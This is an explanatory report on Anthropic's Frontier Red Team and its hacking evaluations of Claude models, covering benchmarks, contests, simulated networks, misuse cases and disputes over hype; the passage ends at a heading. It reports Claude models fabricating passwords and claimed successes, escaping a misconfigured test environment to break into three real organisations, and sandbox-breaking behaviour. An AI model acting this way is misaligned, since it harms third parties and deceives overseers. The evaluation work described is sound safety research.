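# What Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and leaders have said about how soon AI can carry out cyberattacks

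## Who speaks for Anthropic on AI hacking, and what do their tests measure?

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, an American AI company, in 2021. It makes Claude, a family of large language models that write text and computer code and can operate other software. Since early 2025, Anthropic has published test results on how well Claude can break into computer systems, and several of its staff have said publicly how soon they expect AI to carry out cyberattacks with little human help. Most of the results come from the company's Frontier Red Team.

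The Frontier Red Team tries to protect society from Anthropic's own products, as its head, Logan Graham, explained to Goldman (2025) in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*. An ordinary security red team, by contrast, simulates attacks on its own employer to find holes before someone else does. The Frontier Red Team looks for what a model could do in the hands of someone who meant harm, and what next year's model might add. Hacking is one of its three main subjects, along with biological weapons and AI systems that act on their own. Its results help Anthropic decide when a new model needs stricter safeguards. In sworn testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives on 17 December 2025, Graham called the job building "an early warning system". Anthropic says the team's mission now also includes "prototyping defenses" against the risks it finds.

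### The people

The team is small. It had 11 people in December 2024, according to Schechner of the Wall Street Journal, and about 15 researchers in September 2025, according to Goldman. In a CV for the House hearing in December 2025, Graham (2025) gave the same number as Goldman, plus dozens of outside contractors.

Until early 2026 the Frontier Red Team belonged to Anthropic's policy division, under co-founder Jack Clark, and had explicit orders to publicise what it found. Comparable groups at OpenAI and Google DeepMind sit closer to technical research. The team then moved into a new research unit, the Anthropic Institute, on 11 March 2026, going by the date of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). At the same time, Anthropic enlarged its public policy department and put someone other than Clark in charge of it. So the team no longer shares a department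 with the people who deal with governments, though it still answers to Clark.

Graham has run the team since November 2022. He has an Oxford doctorate in machine learning and spent two years advising the British prime minister on science and technology. He told Goldman that he was "AGI-pilled", meaning he believed AI models will keep getting better, and that his colleagues probably leaned that way more than most. That leaning is relevant when judging their forecasts. He still held the post in July 2026, when Revell (2026), in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, reported his appeal for rules that would bind every developer.

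Keane Lucas, a former US Air Force cyber officer with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, is the team member most closely tied to Claude's entries in hacking competitions. His talk at the DEF CON hacker convention, *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (Lucas, 2025), covered Claude's failures as well as its wins. In one contest, Claude made up answers when it got stuck.

Jason Clinton, by contrast, works on the security of Anthropic itself. Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* identified him in April 2025 as chief information security officer. By June 2026, when Clinton (2026) gave a conference keynote, the programme listed him as deputy. In public, he mostly makes forecasts and advises other companies' defenders, and he seldom reports test results.

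### What the tests contain

A software flaw is a mistake in a program. Many flaws are harmless, but some let an outsider make the system do things its owner did not allow. An exploit is a working method or program for doing that. Normally the software's maintainers learn of a flaw and issue a fix, called a patch. A zero-day is a flaw the maintainers don't know about, so even an owner who installs every patch is exposed. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate skills, and a model can be good at the first and poor at the second.

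The most common test of hacking skill, for both people and AI models, is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF. Someone hides a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program or system, and the contestant solves the challenge by breaking in and retrieving it. CTFs are cheap to run and simple to grade, but they are easier than real hacking because the contestant knows a solution exists and usually nobody is trying to force them out of the system.

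A cyber range, which is a simulated computer network, comes closer to a real break-in. It lets testers try a multistage attack, in which an intruder enters the network, moves from machine to machine and ends by stealing data or doing damage. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes work with Carnegie Mellon researchers on ranges of about 50 machines, where a model has to explore the network and coordinate many steps as well as exploit single flaws. A range without active defence, meaning people or software that notice an intrusion and respond while it is under way, is a much easier target than most large companies would be.

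Anthropic generally runs these tests without the filters and monitoring that apply to its customers, to measure the underlying model. A high score therefore indicates what someone could do if those safeguards failed, or with an equally capable model that had none. Open-weight models are the clearest example of the latter, because anyone can download their trained parameters, run them on their own machines and alter them, including to remove any tendency to refuse to help with an attack. Anthropic can close a Claude user's account, but no developer can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

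### How many tries?

Scores also depend on how many attempts the tester allows. Suppose a model solves a certain challenge in 10% of independent tries. The chance that it fails five tries in a row is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so it has about a 41% chance of solving the challenge at least once. With twenty tries, the same model has about an 88% chance.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard challenges, so a model's average on single tries doesn't determine its score on five. A model that always solves one challenge in ten and never solves the others will score 10% however often it tries. A single-try average of 10% can therefore become anything from 10% to 41% on five tries. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of Cybench, a public set of 40 CTFs, within five tries. Its single-try average could have been anywhere between about 8% and 33%.

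An attacker with a private copy of a program can keep trying without being noticed, so the success rate over many attempts matters more. On a monitored network, the single-try rate is the better guide because one clumsy attempt may alert defenders.

Real attackers also have to check for themselves whether they have succeeded, whereas in a CTF the organisers' system checks the flag at once. Graham gave an example in his testimony. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude in attacks on roughly 30 organisations, and it judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Claude frequently produced false passwords or reported successes that had not happened, so the operators had to spend time verifying its results.

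### How much does the model do alone?

The claim that "AI can hack" covers at least four arrangements, and they differ a great deal in how worried one should be:

1. The model advises a person, who does the hacking.
2. The model acts through a purpose-built toolkit, software that turns its instructions into working commands on a network. Here the toolkit's builders have contributed part of the skill. In March 2025 this was the only way Claude could complete a multistage attack on the Carnegie Mellon ranges, with a toolkit called Incalmo.
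3. The model acts alone in a test, with general-purpose tools and nobody steering.
4. The model acts alone against a real target that someone is defending.

Actual cases do not always fit these degrees neatly. In the Chinese campaign, the targets were real and Graham estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. But the attackers built their own framework around the model, picked the targets, and had to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final removal of data. Most of the attempts failed. The campaign was well short of the fourth degree. Yet at the same U.S. House hearing, Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, said such campaigns were possible "with little to no human interaction", an easy mistake to make given the 80 to 90% figure.

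Some of the incidents closest to the fourth degree happened by accident. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the open internet during CTF tests, through a misconfigured test environment, and had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Nobody was steering the models, but they relied on basic techniques and the targets' weak security. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

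### Three questions about timing

"How soon?" needs the same care, because there are three different things one might be asking about.

One question is when a model can do something in a test. The Frontier Red Team is well placed to answer it because the team works with models before their release. Graham addressed this question when he told Congress that models were largely unable to do most basic hacking tasks in 2023, did them reliably in 2024, and beat humans in some competitions in 2025.

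When attackers will use AI for hacking is another question. It depends on which models they can get, how well the filters block misuse, and whether their old methods already work well enough. A separate Threat Intelligence team at Anthropic reports on this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. None of the published misuse cases involved a model of that class, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another on its output. So in these cases at least, attackers weren't using the models that caused the most alarm in tests. It is hard to say how far this generalises, because Anthropic picked the cases for being notable and cannot see what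 people do with other companies' models.

The last is when other developers will have the same ability. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reports that Clark said in an interview that Mythos was "not a special model" and that rivals would soon match it. Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026) reports Clinton's June 2026 estimate that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones in hacking by seven to ten months. If the lag is that short, a company that restricts its model gives defenders only a few extra months.

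AI's first successful cyberattacks in tests and its first use by criminals to run them can be years apart. Someone who predicts that "AI will run cyberattacks within a year" may be right about tests but wrong about criminals, and it is often unclear which the speaker meant.

### Anthropic as a source

Anthropic stands to gain if people believe that AI hacking is a serious threat and that Anthropic understands it better than anyone. It sells AI models and security products, including Claude Security. Its sales page for the security products, *Defend at the pace threats now demand*, quotes a Cisco executive saying that AI capabilities "have crossed a threshold". Anthropic also wants policies and business from governments. Graham used his testimony to ask Congress to put government testing of AI models into law and to keep advanced chips from China. A few months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had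 set up an advisory council of former senators and national security officials, partly to develop its public-sector business. The company is fairly open about the link between research and persuasion. In an early 2026 job advert, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, it told applicants that their work would feed "demonstrations that shape policy discourse".

Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that the team's place under policy showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of scaring lawmakers into rules that would hurt competitors. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie". Huang also has a stake in the dispute, because Nvidia makes the chips whose export Anthropic wants to restrict. Others have accused Anthropic of wanting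 a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei replied in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated one.

There is evidence on the other side. In February 2025, according to Hvylya, which cites an investigation by TIME, the team's worrying results on biological weapons delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days, a modest but real setback. The company also publishes its failures. It found the three break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and it could probably have kept quiet about them for some time. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security and faults in the models' behaviour, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. When Anthropic (2026) launched a programme for defenders in October, it conceded that its earlier effort with Mythos had not yet reduced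 cyber risk enough.

A sceptic can read even Anthropic's admissions as advertising, since a model that hacks three companies by mistake must be powerful. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raised that question. Arguments about motive tend to go unresolved, so it seems more useful to ask which claims others can check.

Scores on public benchmarks are the easiest for outsiders to check. Anyone with access to the model can rerun the tests if Anthropic states how many attempts the model had and which tools it used. Competition organisers keep their own scoreboards. When Claude finds a flaw in a named piece of software, its maintainers can say whether the flaw is real and how bad it is. Outsiders have done a fair amount of such checking on Mythos. The *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*, an online bibliography, lists write-ups on the model by the security firm XBOW,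 the network company Cloudflare and Firefox developers, among others. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, concluded that Anthropic's assessments and the independent ones both pointed to significant advances. American and British government institutes also test Claude before release, but they do so under voluntary agreements, so their access depends on Anthropic's consent.

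Readers must take other claims largely on trust. Clark told Goldman that the scores which most impressed him came from unpublished tests, and that this made them "impossible to game". A model cannot have memorised answers that were never online, but no outsider can repeat the tests either. Claims about misuse are harder still to check. The 80 to 90% estimate for the Chinese campaign comes from Anthropic's investigation of activity on its own service, and Graham described the targets only as foreign governments and global companies. Outsiders can check a forecast without access to Anthropic, as long as the speaker gave a date and said clearly enough what was supposed to happen.

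## How fast did Claude improve at finding and exploiting software flaws?

In March 2025, the Frontier Red Team called 2024 a "zero to one" moment for AI hacking. Its main evidence came from two public sets of capture-the-flag hacking challenges. Intercode consists of challenges for high-school contests, and Claude went from solving less than a quarter of them to nearly all of them in under a year. Cybench consists of professional-level challenges, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of them, up from about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. Anthropic summed this up as a move from high-school to undergraduate level.

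Public challenges can overstate a model's skill, because people post solutions online after a contest and the model may have read them during training. To rule this out, the team wrote additional challenges of its own, and it said these were why it was confident the improvement was real. It published no scores for them in the post, so outsiders could not see how closely the private results matched the public ones.

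The team also reported that Claude struggled with reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and could not yet scout and break into a network without help. Human experts were still better. Anthropic concluded that its models did not yet add substantially to national security risks.

### Seven competitions

Live competitions guard better against memorised answers, because the organisers write new challenges each time, and they also show how people do on the same problems. Keane Lucas entered Claude in PicoCTF, a large student contest, more or less on a whim. He told Axios for *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* that he noticed the contest had started and pasted the first challenge into Claude's ordinary chat window. The team entered seven competitions between February and June 2025 and published all the results that August in Anthropic's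 *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025).

| Competition | Date (2025) | Field | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), qualifier | 8 February | 28 teams | 10th |
| PicoCTF | 7–17 March | 10,460 teams | 297th; solved 32 of 41 |
| HackTheBox AI vs Human | 14–16 March | 161 teams, including 8 AI teams | 30th; solved 19 of 20 |
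| Western Regional CCDC, regional final | 28 March | 9 college teams | 6th |
| PlaidCTF | 4 April | Expert-level contest | Solved none |
| DEF CON CTF qualifier | 12–14 April | Expert-level contest | Solved none |
| Airbnb's invitation-only contest | 24–26 June | About 180 teams from technology companies | 39th; solved 15 of 30 |

The two CCDC events are defence contests, in which each team keeps a vulnerable network running while the organisers attack it. The other five are CTFs.

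Anthropic wrote that Claude did well in many of these competitions, "often placing in the top 25%". Claude placed that high in three of the seven: PicoCTF, HackTheBox (top 19%) and Airbnb (top 22%). It came 10th of 28 and 6th of 9 in the defence contests, and solved nothing at the two hardest events. "Often" is therefore generous, though Anthropic did say straight afterwards that Claude lagged behind the best teams on the hardest challenges. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so Claude's zero there is not as poor a result as it seems.

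Claude placed 297th out of 10,460 teams in PicoCTF, which is the top 2.8%, and Anthropic rounded this to 3%. But 3,927 of those teams never solved a challenge, and presumably many of them did little more than sign up. Among the 6,533 teams that solved at least one, 297th is the top 4.5%. That is still a very good result, though the contest is aimed at high-school students.

Claude's placing at HackTheBox probably understates how well it did. The contest rewarded speed, but the researcher in charge was moving into a new flat and started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic estimates that Claude would have placed 22nd overall and first among the AI teams if it had started on time. Measured from its own start, it kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes. Starting on time would not have helped with the last challenge, which none of the AI teams and only about 14% of the human teams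 solved.

Airbnb's contest showed the same pattern more clearly. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and climbed to fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. If it had just been unlucky on the remaining challenges, it should have solved more of them in that time. In mid-2025, Claude could do the easy part of the work very quickly but couldn't do most of the hard part, however long it had.

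That was already somewhat useful to an attacker, because many real systems have easy flaws. Part of Claude's speed came from running several copies at once on different challenges. Anyone who can pay for more copies can do the same, while adding human experts is harder.

The results also depended on how the team set Claude up. At PicoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher copied challenges into the chat window, and much faster once it could use Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. In the first defence contest, the team gave it an outdated tool by mistake. But the attackers in that contest went easier on Claude than on the human teams, and in the regional final Claude did not have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras.

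Claude sometimes failed in strange ways during long contests. In the regional final, one server greeted every visitor with an animated aquarium made of text characters. A person can stop the animation with a keyboard shortcut, but it filled Claude's working memory, and Claude lost track of its attempt to log on. In the qualifier, after hours of summarising its own notes, Claude stopped defending the network and wrote existentialist philosophy about the nature of security. Anthropic said it did not entirely understand why.

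The security firm Pattern Labs tested the Claude 4 models more formally that summer. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 was much better than earlier models at dropping an approach that wasn't working, but still had trouble sticking to a long plan when something unexpected got in the way.

### Cybench runs out

By October 2025 the team thought AI's effect on cybersecurity had reached "an inflection point". Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) based this partly on criminals' and spies' use of Claude, and partly on a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, where teams used language models to find previously unknown flaws in real software. In tests, the new Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of Cybench within ten attempts, against 35.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model about seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 also scored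 higher with one attempt than Claude Opus 4.1, a flagship model only two months old, scored with ten.

This jump was partly deliberate. Earlier gains in hacking had been a by-product of general improvements to Claude, but for Sonnet 4.5 a small team worked on finding flaws, patching them and testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided training that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploit writing, but finding a flaw is also an attacker's first step. The Sonnet 4.5 result is therefore a better guide to how fast hacking skill can grow when developers work on it than to how fast it grows through general improvements alone.

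The same post included results on real software, from a benchmark called CyberGym. Given a short description of a known flaw in an open-source program, Sonnet 4.5 could trigger it 28.9% of the time on a budget of $2, and 66.7% of the time with thirty attempts, which cost about $45. It also found new flaws in 5% of projects with one attempt and in over 33% with thirty. If every project had the same 5% chance on each attempt, thirty attempts would have found a flaw in about 79% of them, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of projects.

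Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document of test results, with each major model. The guide *Cybench*, which summarises part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, supplies the last four scores in this table:

| Model | Released | Attempts allowed | Cybench solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model in early 2024 | – | 5 | about 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 5 | about a third |
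| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 10 | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 1 | 96% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 1 | 100% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Cutting the number of attempts from five or ten to one made the test harder. Anthropic also left out some of the 40 challenges for technical reasons, three for Sonnet 4.5 and five for the later models, which may have made it easier. Even if Opus 4.6 had failed all five missing challenges, it would still have scored 87.5% on single attempts. In about two years, Claude went from failing nearly all of Cybench to solving nearly all of it on the first attempt.

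In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic called the Cybench test "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models, in a passage that the newsletter writer kenhuangus quotes. The test had already stopped being informative two months earlier, when Opus 4.6 reached 100%, because a test that every new model passes cannot rank them.

### From puzzles to Firefox

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both had perfect scores on Cybench, but their results differed widely when Anthropic tested them on real software. Opus 4.6 had found a number of flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. When Anthropic asked it to turn those flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment.

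The Firefox result also has limits, since the engine is only one component of the browser and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed all of these flaws in the next version. Anthropic also ran the experiment itself. Its paper *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* explains that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for the model at the time. So the company had Mythos Preview look for zero-days and build exploits for them. That can show what a model is capable of, but it gives outsiders little to compare with other models.

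Two harder benchmarks appeared within weeks. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for each step towards full control. ExploitGym has 898 flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. Anthropic acknowledged that academic groups led the work on ExploitGym and that researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contributed.

In June 2026 the Frontier Red Team published a test of whether Mythos Preview could use software patches to build exploits. Most attacks use flaws that the software's makers have fixed but the victim hasn't patched, and a published patch gives attackers clues about what was wrong. The team gave the model patches from January and February, after its training data ended. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reports that, of 21 flaws in the core of Windows, the model could crash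 the machine with 18 and built eight working exploits. The first took 31 minutes and the slowest under six hours, at roughly $2,000 each. It built eight more from 18 Firefox patches. Companies often take weeks to test and install an update, and that delay may no longer be tolerable.

### Was it hype?

Many people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a security blogger complained that Mythos Preview's system card spent only seven of its 244 pages on the claim that the model was too dangerous to release. The blogger said those pages lacked a comparison baseline and never mentioned fuzzers, the standard programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks. The card did compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, but the complaint is stronger when applied to conventional tools, because readers could not tell from those pages how much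 the model added to what defenders already had.

In a June briefing for company boards, flyingpenguin (2026) wrote that Mythos had reported 23,019 flaws, of which people or security firms had verified 1,752, under 8%. There was evidence of fixes for only 75. Checking had fallen far behind, so the unverified reports may still be right, but 23,019 should not be treated as a count of real flaws. The briefing also argued that the model had relied on memory for its showcase example, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, because a fix for the shared code had existed since 2007 and was in the training data. If so, the example is weaker evidence that Mythos can find flaws nobody has seen before, though the flaw would be no less dangerous to FreeBSD users.

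It was also fair to question the attention Mythos Preview received, because a rival's model did just as well. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest capture-the-flag challenges of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%.

The most careful estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the line, meaning that at the previous pace a model that good would have arrived around November 2026. The 90% confidence interval runs from three to thirteen months, so the size of the jump is quite uncertain, but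 even three months is a real jump. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line.

Epoch gave two reasons the models had looked so similar. Some of the early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Models were also scoring near the maximum on several of the tests, as had happened with Cybench. Much of the gap came from newer and harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

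The index mostly measures exploit building, however, and Anthropic had also claimed a leap in finding flaws. The best models had already nearly maxed out every benchmark Epoch knew of for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch relied on looser evidence. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered selected defenders up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

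Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Mozilla rated the model on a par with elite security researchers but saw no new kinds of flaw. Mozilla was among the partners given free access to the model, which Epoch cited as a reason not to treat them as wholly neutral.

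Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them at this mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. This seems right, and it connects finding flaws to exploiting them, since a model that can build an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. That saves the people reading its reports a great deal of time. So the charge of hype has some merit for finding flaws but very little for exploiting them.

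The index has other gaps. Only one of its benchmarks explicitly covers defence. Some of its scores come from the developers' own unpublished tests, and the number of attempts varies between benchmarks. The trend line covers little more than a year, which is a short period for estimating what the normal pace was.

### After Mythos Preview

Anthropic's later models could also be good at finding flaws without being as good at exploiting them. In one of the company's internal tests, models search open-source programs for flaws and then try to exploit what they find. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, caused at least a crash 80% of the time, compared with 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 61.5% for Opus 4.8, Anthropic's main general-release model at that point. In July, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic said it had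 avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks.

That gap had closed by 22 September, when Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in the card. Mythos 5.1, released earlier that month, had been Anthropic's strongest hacking model. Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, and it put filters on the model to block misuse.

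The newest model, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested it on 1,829 flaws that were already public. It rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its filters. These scores may overstate the models' ability, because their training data may have included descriptions of the flaws. With a score near 90%, the test also has little room left to measure further improvement.

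Mozilla's results are harder to explain by memorization. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had achieved in scanning Firefox for flaws, even though each earlier round had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. But the two models worked in separate scanning campaigns, and if Mozilla spent more on the second, some of the doubling may come from the extra spending.

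## When could Claude break into a whole network by itself?

A working exploit typically gets an intruder into one machine. A multistage attack also requires exploring the network, collecting passwords and working out which other machines hold anything valuable, so a model can do well at CTFs and still be poor at attacking a network.

Errors also compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack takes 32 consecutive steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. Its chance of completing all of them is 0.95^32, or about 19%. If it can retry each failed step once, and the second try is independent of the first, the chance rises to about 92%. Retrying only helps, though, if the model detects that a step has failed and nobody removes it from the network before it can try again.

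### A toolkit that writes the commands

Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) built ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines to test whether language models could carry out a multistage attack. Keane Lucas of the Frontier Red Team was one of the researchers. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, has several versions with different titles and models. The March 2025 version covers six models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

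The most realistic network imitated the one at Equifax, an American credit bureau that suffered a huge data theft in 2017. The researchers used a public report on the breach to reproduce the network's layout, software and flaws. To succeed completely, an attacker had to take 48 files from 48 databases. The researchers mapped 246 states an attack could reach along the way.

According to the March 2025 version, three leading models first tried each of the ten networks five times with ordinary command-line tools. None of the 150 runs completed an attack. In the best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took one of 25 files. The researchers also tried PentestGPT, a system in which a person typed in the commands the model suggested, and it got nothing.

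Singer and colleagues then examined the models' commands on two of the networks. Between 28% and 81% of them, depending on the model and the network, could not have helped, for instance because they targeted a weakness that wasn't there. Many others had a sensible aim but contained mistakes. Only 235 commands were both relevant and correct, and 229 of those just found machines on the network. Some mistakes were hard for a model to notice. If it scanned for flaws with the wrong settings, the scan reported none, so the model had no reason to retry and moved on.

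With Incalmo, the toolkit the researchers built, the model chooses a high-level step, such as examining part of the network or moving to a particular machine, and the toolkit works out the commands and runs them. Incalmo also records what the attacker has learned so far and lists possible routes to a target on request.

In the March 2025 version, models with Incalmo fully compromised five of the ten networks and partly compromised four more. On the Equifax network, all six models took at least some of the data, and four took all of it. Without Incalmo, those four models had reached about two of the 246 mapped states (0.8%).

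These counts are generous. A network counted as fully compromised if any of the six models took everything in any of its five tries, so each network faced thirty attempts. Singer and colleagues defended counting the best try on the grounds that attackers can run a model again, which is reasonable if nobody is monitoring the network. Only one of the 60 pairings of a model with a network produced complete success in all five tries. That was Claude 3.5 Haiku on a network inspired by the attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline. Models often stopped after reaching one goal, even though they could have used Incalmo to find out that there was more to take.

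It is also debatable how much of this success is due to the models. When the researchers removed the part of Incalmo that turns high-level steps into commands, no model achieved anything on any network. And Haiku, a small model, took all 25 files from one network with Incalmo, while the larger Sonnet took only one file from the same network without it. The toolkit mattered more than the size of the model. That is only partly reassuring, because once someone has written a toolkit, every model can use it.

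Anthropic's June 2025 summary of the work said that the attacks relied on known flaws and that the networks had no active defence. It also said that the researchers had built some of the tools for these particular scenarios, and that an attacker would need new tools to threaten real networks. According to the March 2025 version of the paper, Incalmo had only five exploits.

### Did better models make the toolkit obsolete?

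In March 2025, Anthropic suggested that better reasoning might make toolkits like Incalmo "obsolete". Little direct evidence supported this at the time. Singer and colleagues had wanted to test o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, but its safeguards stopped it from attempting the attacks.

Pattern Labs' July 2025 evaluation of the Claude 4 models was an early chance to check the prediction, because it included simulated networks as well as CTFs. The results gave the prediction some support but did not confirm it. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 was significantly better at attacks with many steps and consistently succeeded where earlier models had failed. But Anthropic gave no scores in its summary and did not say whether Opus 4 had taken over a whole network unaided. Opus 4 also had trouble with long plans, which would likely hurt it on a network.

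Clearer evidence came in January 2026, when the Frontier Red Team published a post on realistic cyber ranges. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quoted the post's main result, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could now succeed on "a minority of the networks" without a custom toolkit. The model used only standard, freely available security tools. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, about six months after the prediction it partly fulfilled.

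This only partly fulfilled the prediction. According to Anthropic's companion page to the post, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on the Equifax network in two of five tries, and on five of the nine ranges tested it could make no meaningful progress without the toolkit, so at most four of the nine can count as successes. According to the post, Sonnet 4.5 could take all of the simulated personal data in the Equifax test, but the run described on the companion page lists only "2+" database files, compared with 48 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet using Incalmo. The page may show only part of a longer run.

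The same page compares how the two models behaved. With standard tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched its own machine for files, concluded that its environment was too restricted and gave up before it had looked at the target network. Sonnet 4.5 found the target, recognised the software running on it, recalled a well-known flaw in that software and wrote a working exploit.

Better reasoning probably explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. Anthropic thought that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already plan an attack strategically, since it did well when Incalmo handled the details. It lacked technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems on its own. The Equifax network also favours a model that remembers a lot, because the flaw dates from 2017 and was used in the real break-in. Sonnet 4.5 might have needed more help on a network with less famous flaws. But criminals use old flaws too.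 The real Equifax break-in came months after the flaw became public, and Anthropic warned that AI could shorten that interval to hours.

### The British tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on two ranges of its own. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that ends in full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The other, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

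AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the company network from start to finish. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete the industrial range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so AISI cautioned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

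A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in three of ten.

Ten attempts is a small sample. Even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would beat the older by at least this much on the company network almost one time in five. The industrial result is better evidence of improvement, since no model had completed that range before. If AISI's first tests used the unfinished version of Mythos Preview that Epoch AI described, they may understate the abilities of the version defenders received in April.

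Models also get further in an attack when they use more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing power used during the attack produced roughly the same further progress, and AISI saw no sign of this levelling off. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). Its scores therefore partly reflect that limit, and an attacker who could afford more tokens could presumably do better.

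But AISI's networks were easier than most real ones in other ways. They were small, and the model started with access to them. No defenders or defensive software responded, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

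That caveat matters because a monitored network may not allow retries. A model could complete an undefended range most of the time and a defended one almost never. AISI said it was building ranges with active defences to test this.

These results were also getting old by the end of 2026. Anthropic had released several stronger hacking models since May, including Mythos 5.2 in November, so the Mythos Preview counts are better read as a minimum for what Claude can do on such a range than as its current limit.

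### Doubling every few months

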